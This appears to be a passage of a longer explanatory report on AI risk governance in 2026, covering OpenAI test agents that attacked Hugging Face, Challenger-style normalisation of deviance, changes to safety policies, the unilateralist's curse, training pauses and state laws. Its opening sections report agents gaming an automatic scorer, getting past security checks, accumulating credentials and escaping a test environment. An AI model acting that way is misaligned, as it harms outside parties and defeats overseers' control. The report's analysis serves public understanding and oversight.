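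The public hears about most such incidents only if the company reports them. Hugging Face noticed the July attack because it was the victim, but outsiders would not notice a model that misbehaved entirely within its developer's systems. OpenAI has acknowledged that there is no clear standard for reporting misalignment in training and testing, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*.

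### What follows from these incidents

OpenAI's agents were misaligned, and they harmed an outside company before anyone had decided to release them or use them for real work. This is a small example of what Carlsmith calls unintentional deployment. A catastrophe could therefore begin during a test if the system were capable enough.

The incidents are much weaker evidence that current models have lasting aims of their own. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the July model had gone "rogue" only in the sense that its behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, not that it had developed malicious goals. The agents were trying to pass a test. They tried to fool an automatic scorer and sometimes to get past security checks, but the investigators found very little reasoning about hiding from people. A system with a lasting aim would have more reason to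 stay hidden, and might have avoided the activity that set off the alarm.

Some of the behaviour looked like the early steps of power-seeking. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Nearly all wanted information about the scorer, and 66 also showed a broader interest in gaining infrastructure or credentials. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to the internal service. A series of agents can therefore build up access over time even if none of them has an aim that lasts beyond its own task.

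The agents also did not show that they could cause a catastrophe. They got into computer systems and took data, but they did not keep control of those systems once people responded. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Still, a model that helps build its successor would not have to break into its developer's research systems, as the July agents did, because it would already have access.

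OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot". In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra gives the personal view that it might be the last warning shot we get. That is a guess, but a more capable system could plausibly do much more damage before anyone noticed.

### Should the strongest models stay internal?

By November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest models could be released safely, according to Mills, who cites more than two dozen anonymous sources. Some people in the debate want to keep future frontier models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through products for science, mathematics and business, without direct access to the models. Others want the companies to stop training new models. It is not clear how many people hold each view.

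Keeping a model internal has advantages. Criminals can't use it to design a weapon or attack a bank unless they steal it, and its developer can watch a few thousand users more closely than many millions. If misuse by the public were the main danger, this might be enough.

Keeping a model internal does much less about misalignment. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. An internal model can still write flawed code for its successor or attack other companies, and fewer outsiders would be able to find its faults. The company would also still get much of the commercial reward by using the model to speed up its research. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills already fear that executives will put profit before safety, and outsiders would find it harder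 to see whether they had.

An internal-only rule would not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI already treated the research model that did most of the damage as internal.

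## How do organisations come to accept risks they once refused?

OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July 2026 after its staff had repaired the flaw the agents had used, so they had some reason to think the trouble was over. Organisations often take on a growing risk through reasonable steps like this one. People who would have refused the final level of risk at the start may never face a single decision about whether to accept it.

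### Many small steps

Developers release models in series, and each model is usually a modest improvement on the last. Suppose a company will release any model that is at most 1.5 times as risky as its predecessor. If the first model has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe, the eleventh could have a 0.58% chance, although nobody approved a large increase. A company with a fixed limit of 0.1% would not have released the seventh.

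A developer might also widen a model's access gradually, letting it answer questions, then write code that people check, then run code unsupervised. Each stage that passes without trouble seems to justify the next, even though the next gives the model more opportunities to do harm.

Dependence on a model makes it harder to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many customers protested that it brought the old model back for paying users within days. Developers also come to depend on their own models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but even if the model only doubled their speed, withdrawing it would halve their output.

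There is still a good case for releasing models gradually. In April 2025, users found that an update to GPT-4o flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company's automatic tests and a small trial with users had given good results, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Wider use revealed the fault while the company could still easily reverse the update. Gradual release also gives customers and legislators time to adapt. It works less well against a system that behaves well until it has enough power to misbehave successfully, because it would pass every stage and give its developer a reason to move to the next.

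### Handing over a whole society

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply the same idea to society in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. About 60% of US output goes to workers as pay, and about 70% of output is consumer spending, so companies have to make what people want. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach households and companies would have less reason to serve them. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to care what its citizens thought.

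People can lose control of the economy to AI without anyone intending it. A company whose managers approve every investment may lose business to a rival that lets AI decide faster, until it lets AI decide too. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so employers find fewer skilled applicants and use more AI. Companies that grow rich this way can pay to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. In the milder outcome, people are richer than before but have little say in how the economy develops. In the worst outcome, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

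The outcome in this account could occur even if every AI system did what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems isn't enough. They also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this outcome.

This argument depends on AI outcompeting people in almost every role while governments fail to respond. Retired people do little paid work but still have considerable influence in democracies, so people can lose their economic usefulness without immediately losing power. A slow change would give voters time to notice it, although there would be no single launch for them to stop.

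### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Its two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber rings sealed each joint. In the cold that morning, the rings in one joint failed to seal, and hot gas burned through.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's managers mostly followed the safety rules, but that over several years they and the engineers changed their idea of an acceptable flight. She calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs as normal because nothing bad has happened yet. She rejects the common explanation that the managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to their schedule.

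The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings that sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They tested rings with deeper damage, which still sealed, and concluded that they had a safety margin. In January 1985, after the coldest launch up to then, they found soot behind a main ring, so gas had got past it. They suspected the cold, which was rare in Florida, but judged the risk acceptable. After a flight that April, they found that a main ring had failed completely and that gas had damaged the backup. They concluded that the main ring had never sealed properly and that a stronger leak test would catch the problem. NASA formally restricted launches because of the joint, then waived the restriction for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

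Each time NASA accepted damage to the rubber rings that sealed the space shuttle's booster joints, engineers had tests or calculations to support the judgement, and each safe landing seemed to confirm it. On the evening before Challenger's launch in 1986, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, recommended waiting until it was at least 12°C. NASA's booster managers challenged the evidence, partly because gas had also leaked past the rings on a warm launch. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later pointed out that the people discussing the launch that evening had compared only the flights with damage. Rings had been damaged on all four flights launched below 18°C, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

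Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer. One told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and they reversed the recommendation without the engineers' agreement. NASA's booster managers now had the contractor's signed approval. They did not mention the dispute to the senior officials responsible for the launch, who went ahead without knowing of it. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who had argued for a delay, blamed the managers much more directly than Vaughan does. But overruling the engineers would have been harder if everyone had not already become used to damaged rings.

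OpenAI's staff made a similar judgement in June 2026, when they saw test agents using an internal service as a message board and decided the run did not need to stop. Unlike NASA, OpenAI has since paused training in response to its incidents. AI developers also have less evidence than NASA's engineers, who could recover the boosters after each flight and measure the damage.

### Who is responsible?

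People are less likely to act when they think somebody else could. In an experiment by Darley and Latané (1968), students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently have a seizure. Of those who believed that nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others were listening.

Responsibility can spread in the same way at an AI company. A researcher who finds a worrying result tells a manager, who may assume the testing team will object if it matters. The testing team estimates the danger and leaves executives to decide whether to accept it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision and then inform the board. The board and an independent trust, which appoints some of the directors, must approve a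 decision only when it depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk already posed by other companies' models.

Outside evaluators can't take over this responsibility. Brinsa describes METR's study of Anthropic between August and October 2026, in which the company could refuse requests for information and METR did not try the unreleased models. METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic decided which evidence METR could publish. Anthropic told METR that it withheld material that could help other developers move faster. METR has no power to approve or stop a launch, though customers might assume that an independent body has approved the product.

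Anthropic has rules that make staff less likely to stay silent about problems. One named officer is responsible for applying the policy, staff can report breaches anonymously, and at least 200 employees must receive the full risk reports. With more readers, somebody is more likely to spot a problem, but each may also expect someone else to raise it.

### Do companies keep their safety rules?

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. A company that writes these rules early can decide what it would refuse before it has a valuable model to sell.

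In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework allowing it to change its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to the clause. The clause's weakness is that the least careful developer could set the standard. If safeguards were scored out of ten, OpenAI could lower its own from eight to four after a rival released a system with a score of three. OpenAI could also argue that releasing a similar system would add little to the overall risk because the rival's was already in use.

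Anthropic has made a bigger change. It used to set out the safeguards that would keep risk acceptable at each level of capability, and had committed to pausing if it could not provide them, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Firstpost reports that the company dropped that commitment in February 2026, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The company argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research. It admits this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Its policy now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

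Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses its AI research threshold in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions match theirs. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies, which seems likely in a close race. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

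In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has basically given up firm commitments in favour of arguments it finds reasonable. He still credits the earlier policy with stronger safeguards and with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks.

Anthropic has also made smaller changes, which it lists with its reasons in the policy:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
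|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | It allows up to six months of improvements to a model, not three, before a full new assessment | Frequent tests took time away from thorough ones |
| October 2024 | An early threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt now prompts more testing, not automatic safeguards | Models at that level would not need the stronger safeguards |
| May 2025 | The security standard for its more dangerous models no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats did not depend on theft |
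| July 2026 | The AI research threshold does not count as crossed if AI only keeps overall progress steady | The threshold should detect AI progress that speeds itself up |

Each reason is plausible, but all four changes make the rules easier to satisfy. The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic first applied that security standard to a model. Other revisions have made the rules stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the independent trust the power to demand outside reviews of its risk reports.

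### A threshold that nobody could measure exactly

Anthropic's AI research threshold is meant to identify when AI is dramatically speeding up its own development. One way to cross it is for capabilities to improve as much in one year as they would have in two before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the speedup. If better methods and more computing together normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times as effective.

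In August 2026, Anthropic publicly put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and called exceeding two overall plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that this was the background to METR's view, published on 5 November, that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July. It adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gives her personal view that Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold by now.

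Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November that it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. The day before the second statement, Anthropic had judged that its newest model did not meet the threshold. This is compatible with what it told investors, because the judgement concerned a single model and the statement concerned the company's expected progress.

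Under Anthropic's current policy, crossing the threshold commits the company to outside review of heavily redacted risk reports and to plans such as recording all critical work on AI development, but does not automatically require it to stop. Twenty days later, it nevertheless announced a delay to its next model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic chose when to slow down and for how long. If it had kept its old commitment to pause, outsiders could have held it to that rule.

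Vaughan's account fits only part of this. NASA's limits shifted without anyone noticing how far, whereas Anthropic published its revised policies and blamed competition for the biggest change rather than claiming the danger had shrunk. It has also sometimes chosen the more cautious answer. According to Webull, it raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low even though it thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low".

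AI developers resemble NASA more closely when the evidence is uncertain. Brinsa reports that METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. No company could tell from such data whether the speed-up had passed two. Mowshowitz expects developers to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obviously risky model that technically falls short. Developers might often be right to make such exceptions, but NASA's engineers also had good reasons each time they accepted more damage to the rings.

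### Who works at AI companies, and what they stand to lose

The people who make these judgements are not a random sample of experts. Suppose 100 qualified researchers could work at a frontier company. Forty put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, thirty at 5%, twenty at 20% and ten at 50%, which gives an average of 10.9%. If half of the group at 20% and nine of the ten at 50% refuse to join, the average among the remaining 81 is 5.4%. An executive who surveyed the staff would get about half the original estimate, although nobody had changed their mind. Selection can also work the other way, since some people join Anthropic because they are worried about AI.

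Large surveys can't show which effect is stronger. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%. That figure combines answers from academics and company staff. Even if employees of frontier companies gave lower estimates, this would not show whether they were less worried when they joined or became less worried afterwards. Researchers would need to survey the same people before and after they took the job to find out.

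Psychologists have found that people's interests affect what they sincerely believe. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes experiments in which pairs of participants read the same documents from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, with one playing the injured person and the other the defendant. They predicted the judge's award and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The injured person was claiming $100,000, and participants in that role predicted awards about $14,500 higher on average than those playing the defendant. When people learned their roles only after reading the documents, the gap fell by about half. Role also affected professional auditors in an experiment described in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002). Those who imagined that the company had hired them were 30% more likely to approve its accounts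 than those who imagined working for an outside investor.

These experiments involved small stakes or imaginary clients, but they suggest that sincere employees can misread the evidence, especially if they first study it after joining. AI staff have much more at stake, including well-paid jobs, shares and the belief that their work does good. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected his refusal to cost most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not enforce such agreements. But caution does not always cost shareholders money. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped when it announced the delay.

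When employees resign in protest, the public learns about problems, but fewer critics remain inside the company. Jan Leike, who had analysed alignment taxes while at OpenAI, left in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, a rival. Benton and Zarkesh have since left Anthropic and criticised it. People who leave are not a representative sample of staff, and their accounts may exaggerate problems that their former colleagues overlook.

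Critics have interests of their own. Safety groups raise money from people who fear AI, and writers can attract readers with alarming predictions. A former employee who has publicly condemned a company would be embarrassed to decide that it was right. Evaluators may be gentler because they need companies to keep giving them access. Discounting only the companies' views would therefore be unfair.

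Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Employees of frontier companies have publicly called for restraint, although they could lose money and standing in a slowdown. A report that AI is safe would be more convincing from a group that raises money by warning about AI's dangers than from the company selling it.

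## Would caution by the leading developers be enough?

Even if the leading AI companies resisted all these pressures and held back every system they had doubts about, another developer could still wrongly judge a similar system safe and deploy it. As more developers become able to build such a system, it becomes more likely that at least one will make this mistake.

### The unilateralist's curse

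*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when each member of a group can act alone in a way that affects everyone. In one example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. The discovery soon becomes widely known, so the most optimistic scientist has decided for the whole group.

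If each of N developers has an independent probability p of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the probability that at least one deploys it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 10%, this is 10% with one developer, 41% with five and 65% with ten.

A dangerous system could be deployed even if none of these developers is greedy or reckless. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good and overestimates the value of an action as often as they underestimate it. The group's average estimate may be quite accurate, but the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth. Competition between companies would make the problem worse by making each one more likely to go ahead.

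The curse is stronger when people's errors are large compared with the harm. In the model, if the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), each person has a 16% chance of thinking the action is good, and the chance that at least one of four people acts is about 50%. If the harm is twice as large, that chance falls to 9%. The enormous harm of an AI catastrophe should therefore make mistakes rarer, but developers have such poor evidence about an AI's hidden aims that their errors could be enormous too.

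### Shared errors and shared evidence

Real developers' mistakes aren't independent, because they use similar tests and read the same research. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a dangerous system has a fault that every developer's tests miss. If the system has no such fault, each developer independently has a 5.3% chance of misjudging it. Each developer's total chance of error is still 10%.

| Developers | Chance that at least one deploys, independent errors | Chance that at least one deploys, partly shared errors |
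|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 28% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |

When developers tend to make the same errors, it is less likely that at least one of them is wrong but more likely that all of them are. If five developers decided by majority vote, they would wrongly approve the system 0.9% of the time if their errors were independent, and about 5% of the time if their errors were partly shared.

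Sharing evidence helps much more. In the model, if the harm is as large as the typical error in people's estimates of it, and five people each act on their own estimate, there is a 58% chance that somebody acts. If they average their five estimates and act on the result, the chance falls to about 1%. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that people often still disagree after seeing the same facts, and that the facts can be dangerous to spread. For example, an AI company's evidence about its system's abilities might help rivals build a similar one.

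### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone become less willing to do so. One way is to demand more convincing evidence. In their model, if four people are able to act, each should do so only if the benefit looks at least as large as a typical error in estimating it. Another way is to obey a law or majority vote they disagree with. If no vote is possible, they can consider how one would probably go. An AI company that followed this rule would not deploy a system if most of the companies able to build it had decided against deploying it.

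The result of a vote depends on who takes part. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a vote among only those able to take an action leaves out people who could have gained that ability but chose not to because they thought the action was wrong. A vote among frontier developers would leave out everyone who refused to build frontier AI because of the risk, as well as the public, who would bear most of the harm. National laws don't fully solve the problem either, because the country with the most favorable view of an action is the most likely to allow it.

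*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the principle of conformity, and Bostrom and colleagues partly concede this. Much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials who could have leaked them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful defiance better than failed defiance, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection is also weaker for dangerously misaligned AI, because society can learn from a bad decision only if it survives.

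The curse can also stop people from being cautious. If a joint pause needs the consent of all five developers, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking that a worthwhile pause would do harm, there is a 41% chance that at least one refuses.

### How other developers catch up

Only a few companies can build the most capable models at any time, but the others are not far behind. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run or modify them, are Chinese and also some months behind the frontier. The true gaps may be larger, because the leading companies have stronger unreleased models.

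Capabilities spread because researchers publish many of their methods and employees take what they know to new companies. Better methods and chips also make it cheaper to train a model of a given ability. If the cost fell to a fifth of its previous level each year, a model that cost $500 million to train would cost $20 million two years later, which many more organisations could afford.

Developers can also imitate a stronger model by training their own on its outputs, which is called distillation. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) that, according to one US official, Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model itself rather than an imitation, without paying for any research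 or training.

A company that publishes an open-weight model can't withdraw it, because other people already have copies. Those people can also train the model further to remove its safeguards. If researchers later discover a serious fault, the company can only warn people.

Caution by the leaders becomes less valuable as more developers catch up. In the example with five developers, if the three most advanced became perfectly careful, the chance that somebody deploys the dangerous system would fall from 41% to 19%. If six more developers then reached the same level, it would rise to 57%. But if the three leaders had used the time to find a better test, and sharing it cut everyone else's chance of error from 10% to 2%, the chance that at least one of the other eight deploys the system would be 15%. Leaders can therefore do more by sharing what they learn about safety than by only holding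 back their own systems.

### Attempts at restraint in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI capabilities might soon grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow frontier AI development, but the statement did not commit any company to slowing down. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

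OpenAI did stop by itself later that month, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Kahn, it paused training for two weeks while it improved its security and monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that when the company announced the pause on 18 August, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Gao's comment was therefore too strong as a prediction about short pauses. Still, OpenAI was responding to a failure of its own security, which it had a strong reason of its own to fix before continuing.

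In September, company leaders endorsed a slower pace for the whole industry. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that this followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned of "a strong chance that we could all die". On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay calling for a slowdown and promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to Anthropic's systems. Elon Musk replied that Amodei was right, and Altman also called for slower development.

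Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the idea. President Trump said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. The Chinese government called the proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had made it easier for China to suspect his motives by also warning in his essay that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world.

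Eight days after the essay, another OpenAI model got out of its test environment, and the company paused training of its most capable models again. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days (Radar Digital, 2026, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*).

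On 30 November, Anthropic announced its six-week pre-training delay and its 14-day wait before using new frontier models for capabilities research. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on the same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. When OpenAI published its figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to cross common perplexity limits until they can understand and monitor AI better.

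Amodei says that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, so in that respect it went further than OpenAI's pauses. But outsiders can't easily check what a pause involves. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pre-training one set of models and would spend the six weeks on post-training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a pretence.

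### How much time does a delay buy?

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group used its model of how AI speeds up its own development to compare when AI reaches certain abilities with and without the delay. The range of possible results is wide because the model's assumptions are uncertain. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

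The estimate is so low because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods and running experiments with existing models. When pre-training starts in January, they can use what they learned, so the new model will probably be better than it would have been in November.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But if the AI Futures Project is right, Anthropic will recover nearly all the lost time before capabilities become dangerous, so the delay will also barely reduce its lead in the long run. If Amodei is right that the delay takes away a large part of the company's lead, it probably also postpones dangerous capabilities by more than a few days.

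Waiting before using a new model for research more directly affects how AI speeds up its own development. Lifland estimates the effect on two milestones, AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do nearly all office work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same forecasting model to estimate the effect on superintelligence (ASI).

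| Wait after each new model | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to AI that does nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

Anthropic has promised to try the shorter wait, and Amodei wants the law to require the longer one. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day wait gains about a third of a year, but Amodei's first essay hoped for an extra year or two. The two analyses rely on the same model, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland also generously assumes that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

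### Can competitors agree to slow down?

If all the leading companies agreed to slow down, none would lose ground to the others. But US antitrust law makes such an agreement risky, because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer customers. A company can lawfully delay a model on its own, but if four companies agreed to delay theirs, customers could argue that the companies had conspired to deprive them of better products.

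According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Similar public statements are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a secret deal would be, but even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers nervous about safety talks with rivals.

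A safety motive may not be enough to defend an agreement between competitors in court. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was harmful. Courts are usually more lenient towards shared technical standards, so AI companies would probably find it legally safer to agree on how to test a model than on when to release one, although an agreement on timing would do more to end a race.

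Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but said that guidance from regulators would be useful.

Governments can also invite companies to sign a common agreement. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. These alerts could help other developers avoid the same mistakes. But the agreement sets no deadlines and no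 common limit on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

### What careful leaders can achieve

Even a short delay gives safety researchers more time with the most capable models. The delay helps most if a company spends it on safety, as Anthropic says it is doing by moving staff from capabilities research. A leader that slows down may also slow the developers who copy it, because those that rely heavily on distillation can't learn from a model that doesn't exist yet.

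Some of this benefit disappears when the pause ends. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that if a limit stops companies from training stronger models but not from inventing better methods, unused methods will accumulate. A company that later broke the limit could catch up very quickly, and someone could leak or steal the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues still support Pachocki's proposal, because the limit would do harm overall only if the faster progress afterwards outweighed the time gained, though they would prefer one that also restricted work on new training methods.

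Careful leaders can also show that a precaution is practical, which makes it harder for others to refuse it. Amodei writes that after Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators inside the company, a White House accord advocated similar steps for the whole industry. The commitment may have influenced the accord, but recent incidents had already given officials their own reasons to want more oversight.

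Companies that already follow a rule also have a commercial reason to want a law that makes their rivals follow it. Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards the legislation he proposes. Lawmakers should be careful with such proposals, because a company may prefer rules that suit the way it works. But of these measures, only a law could restrain an American developer that does not want to be careful.

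Such a law may take too long to pass. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects superintelligence around early 2028 if nobody slows down, and argues that avoiding a catastrophe may require developers to pause or slow down greatly within six to 12 months. He thinks persuading the companies to do this without waiting for the government is one of the most promising approaches. By Amodei's estimate of the lead over China, though, Chinese developers would catch up within about a year if only American companies paused.

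## Would governments stop a system that nobody can verify?

A government can restrain developers who don't want to be careful, which their more careful rivals cannot do. To stop a dangerous deployment, it would have to know that the system exists, be able to judge how dangerous it is, have the legal power to block it, and be willing to use that power.

### What developers must tell governments

In the United States, the main duties come from state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the law prescribes no particular standards. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

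SB 53 covers internal deployment only weakly. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential. On the three-month schedule, a company that starts using a new model the day after sending a summary could use it for nearly three months before the state learned of it. At METR's estimated rate of progress, time horizons grow by almost 80% in that time.

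Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and say whether each one involved internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules, and a new state office will be able to add to them, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the definition quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, critical incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, and investigators found very little reasoning about hiding from people, so it is unclear whether a similar attack would count.

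Illinois enacted a comparable law in mid-2026. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early and may leave people unprotected if they wait. They defend California's approach as a way out of this dilemma, because a law that makes companies disclose evidence can inform better rules later. They accept that California still needs stronger evaluation and a way to deal with AI that fully automates its own development.

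The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when the computation used to train a general-purpose model passes a threshold. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers or order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply, including by assessing risks during development. But the Act's duties mostly apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so a company that used its strongest model only for its own research in California would avoid most of them.

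### Who could block a system?

Neither California nor New York requires a developer to get permission before deploying a system. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

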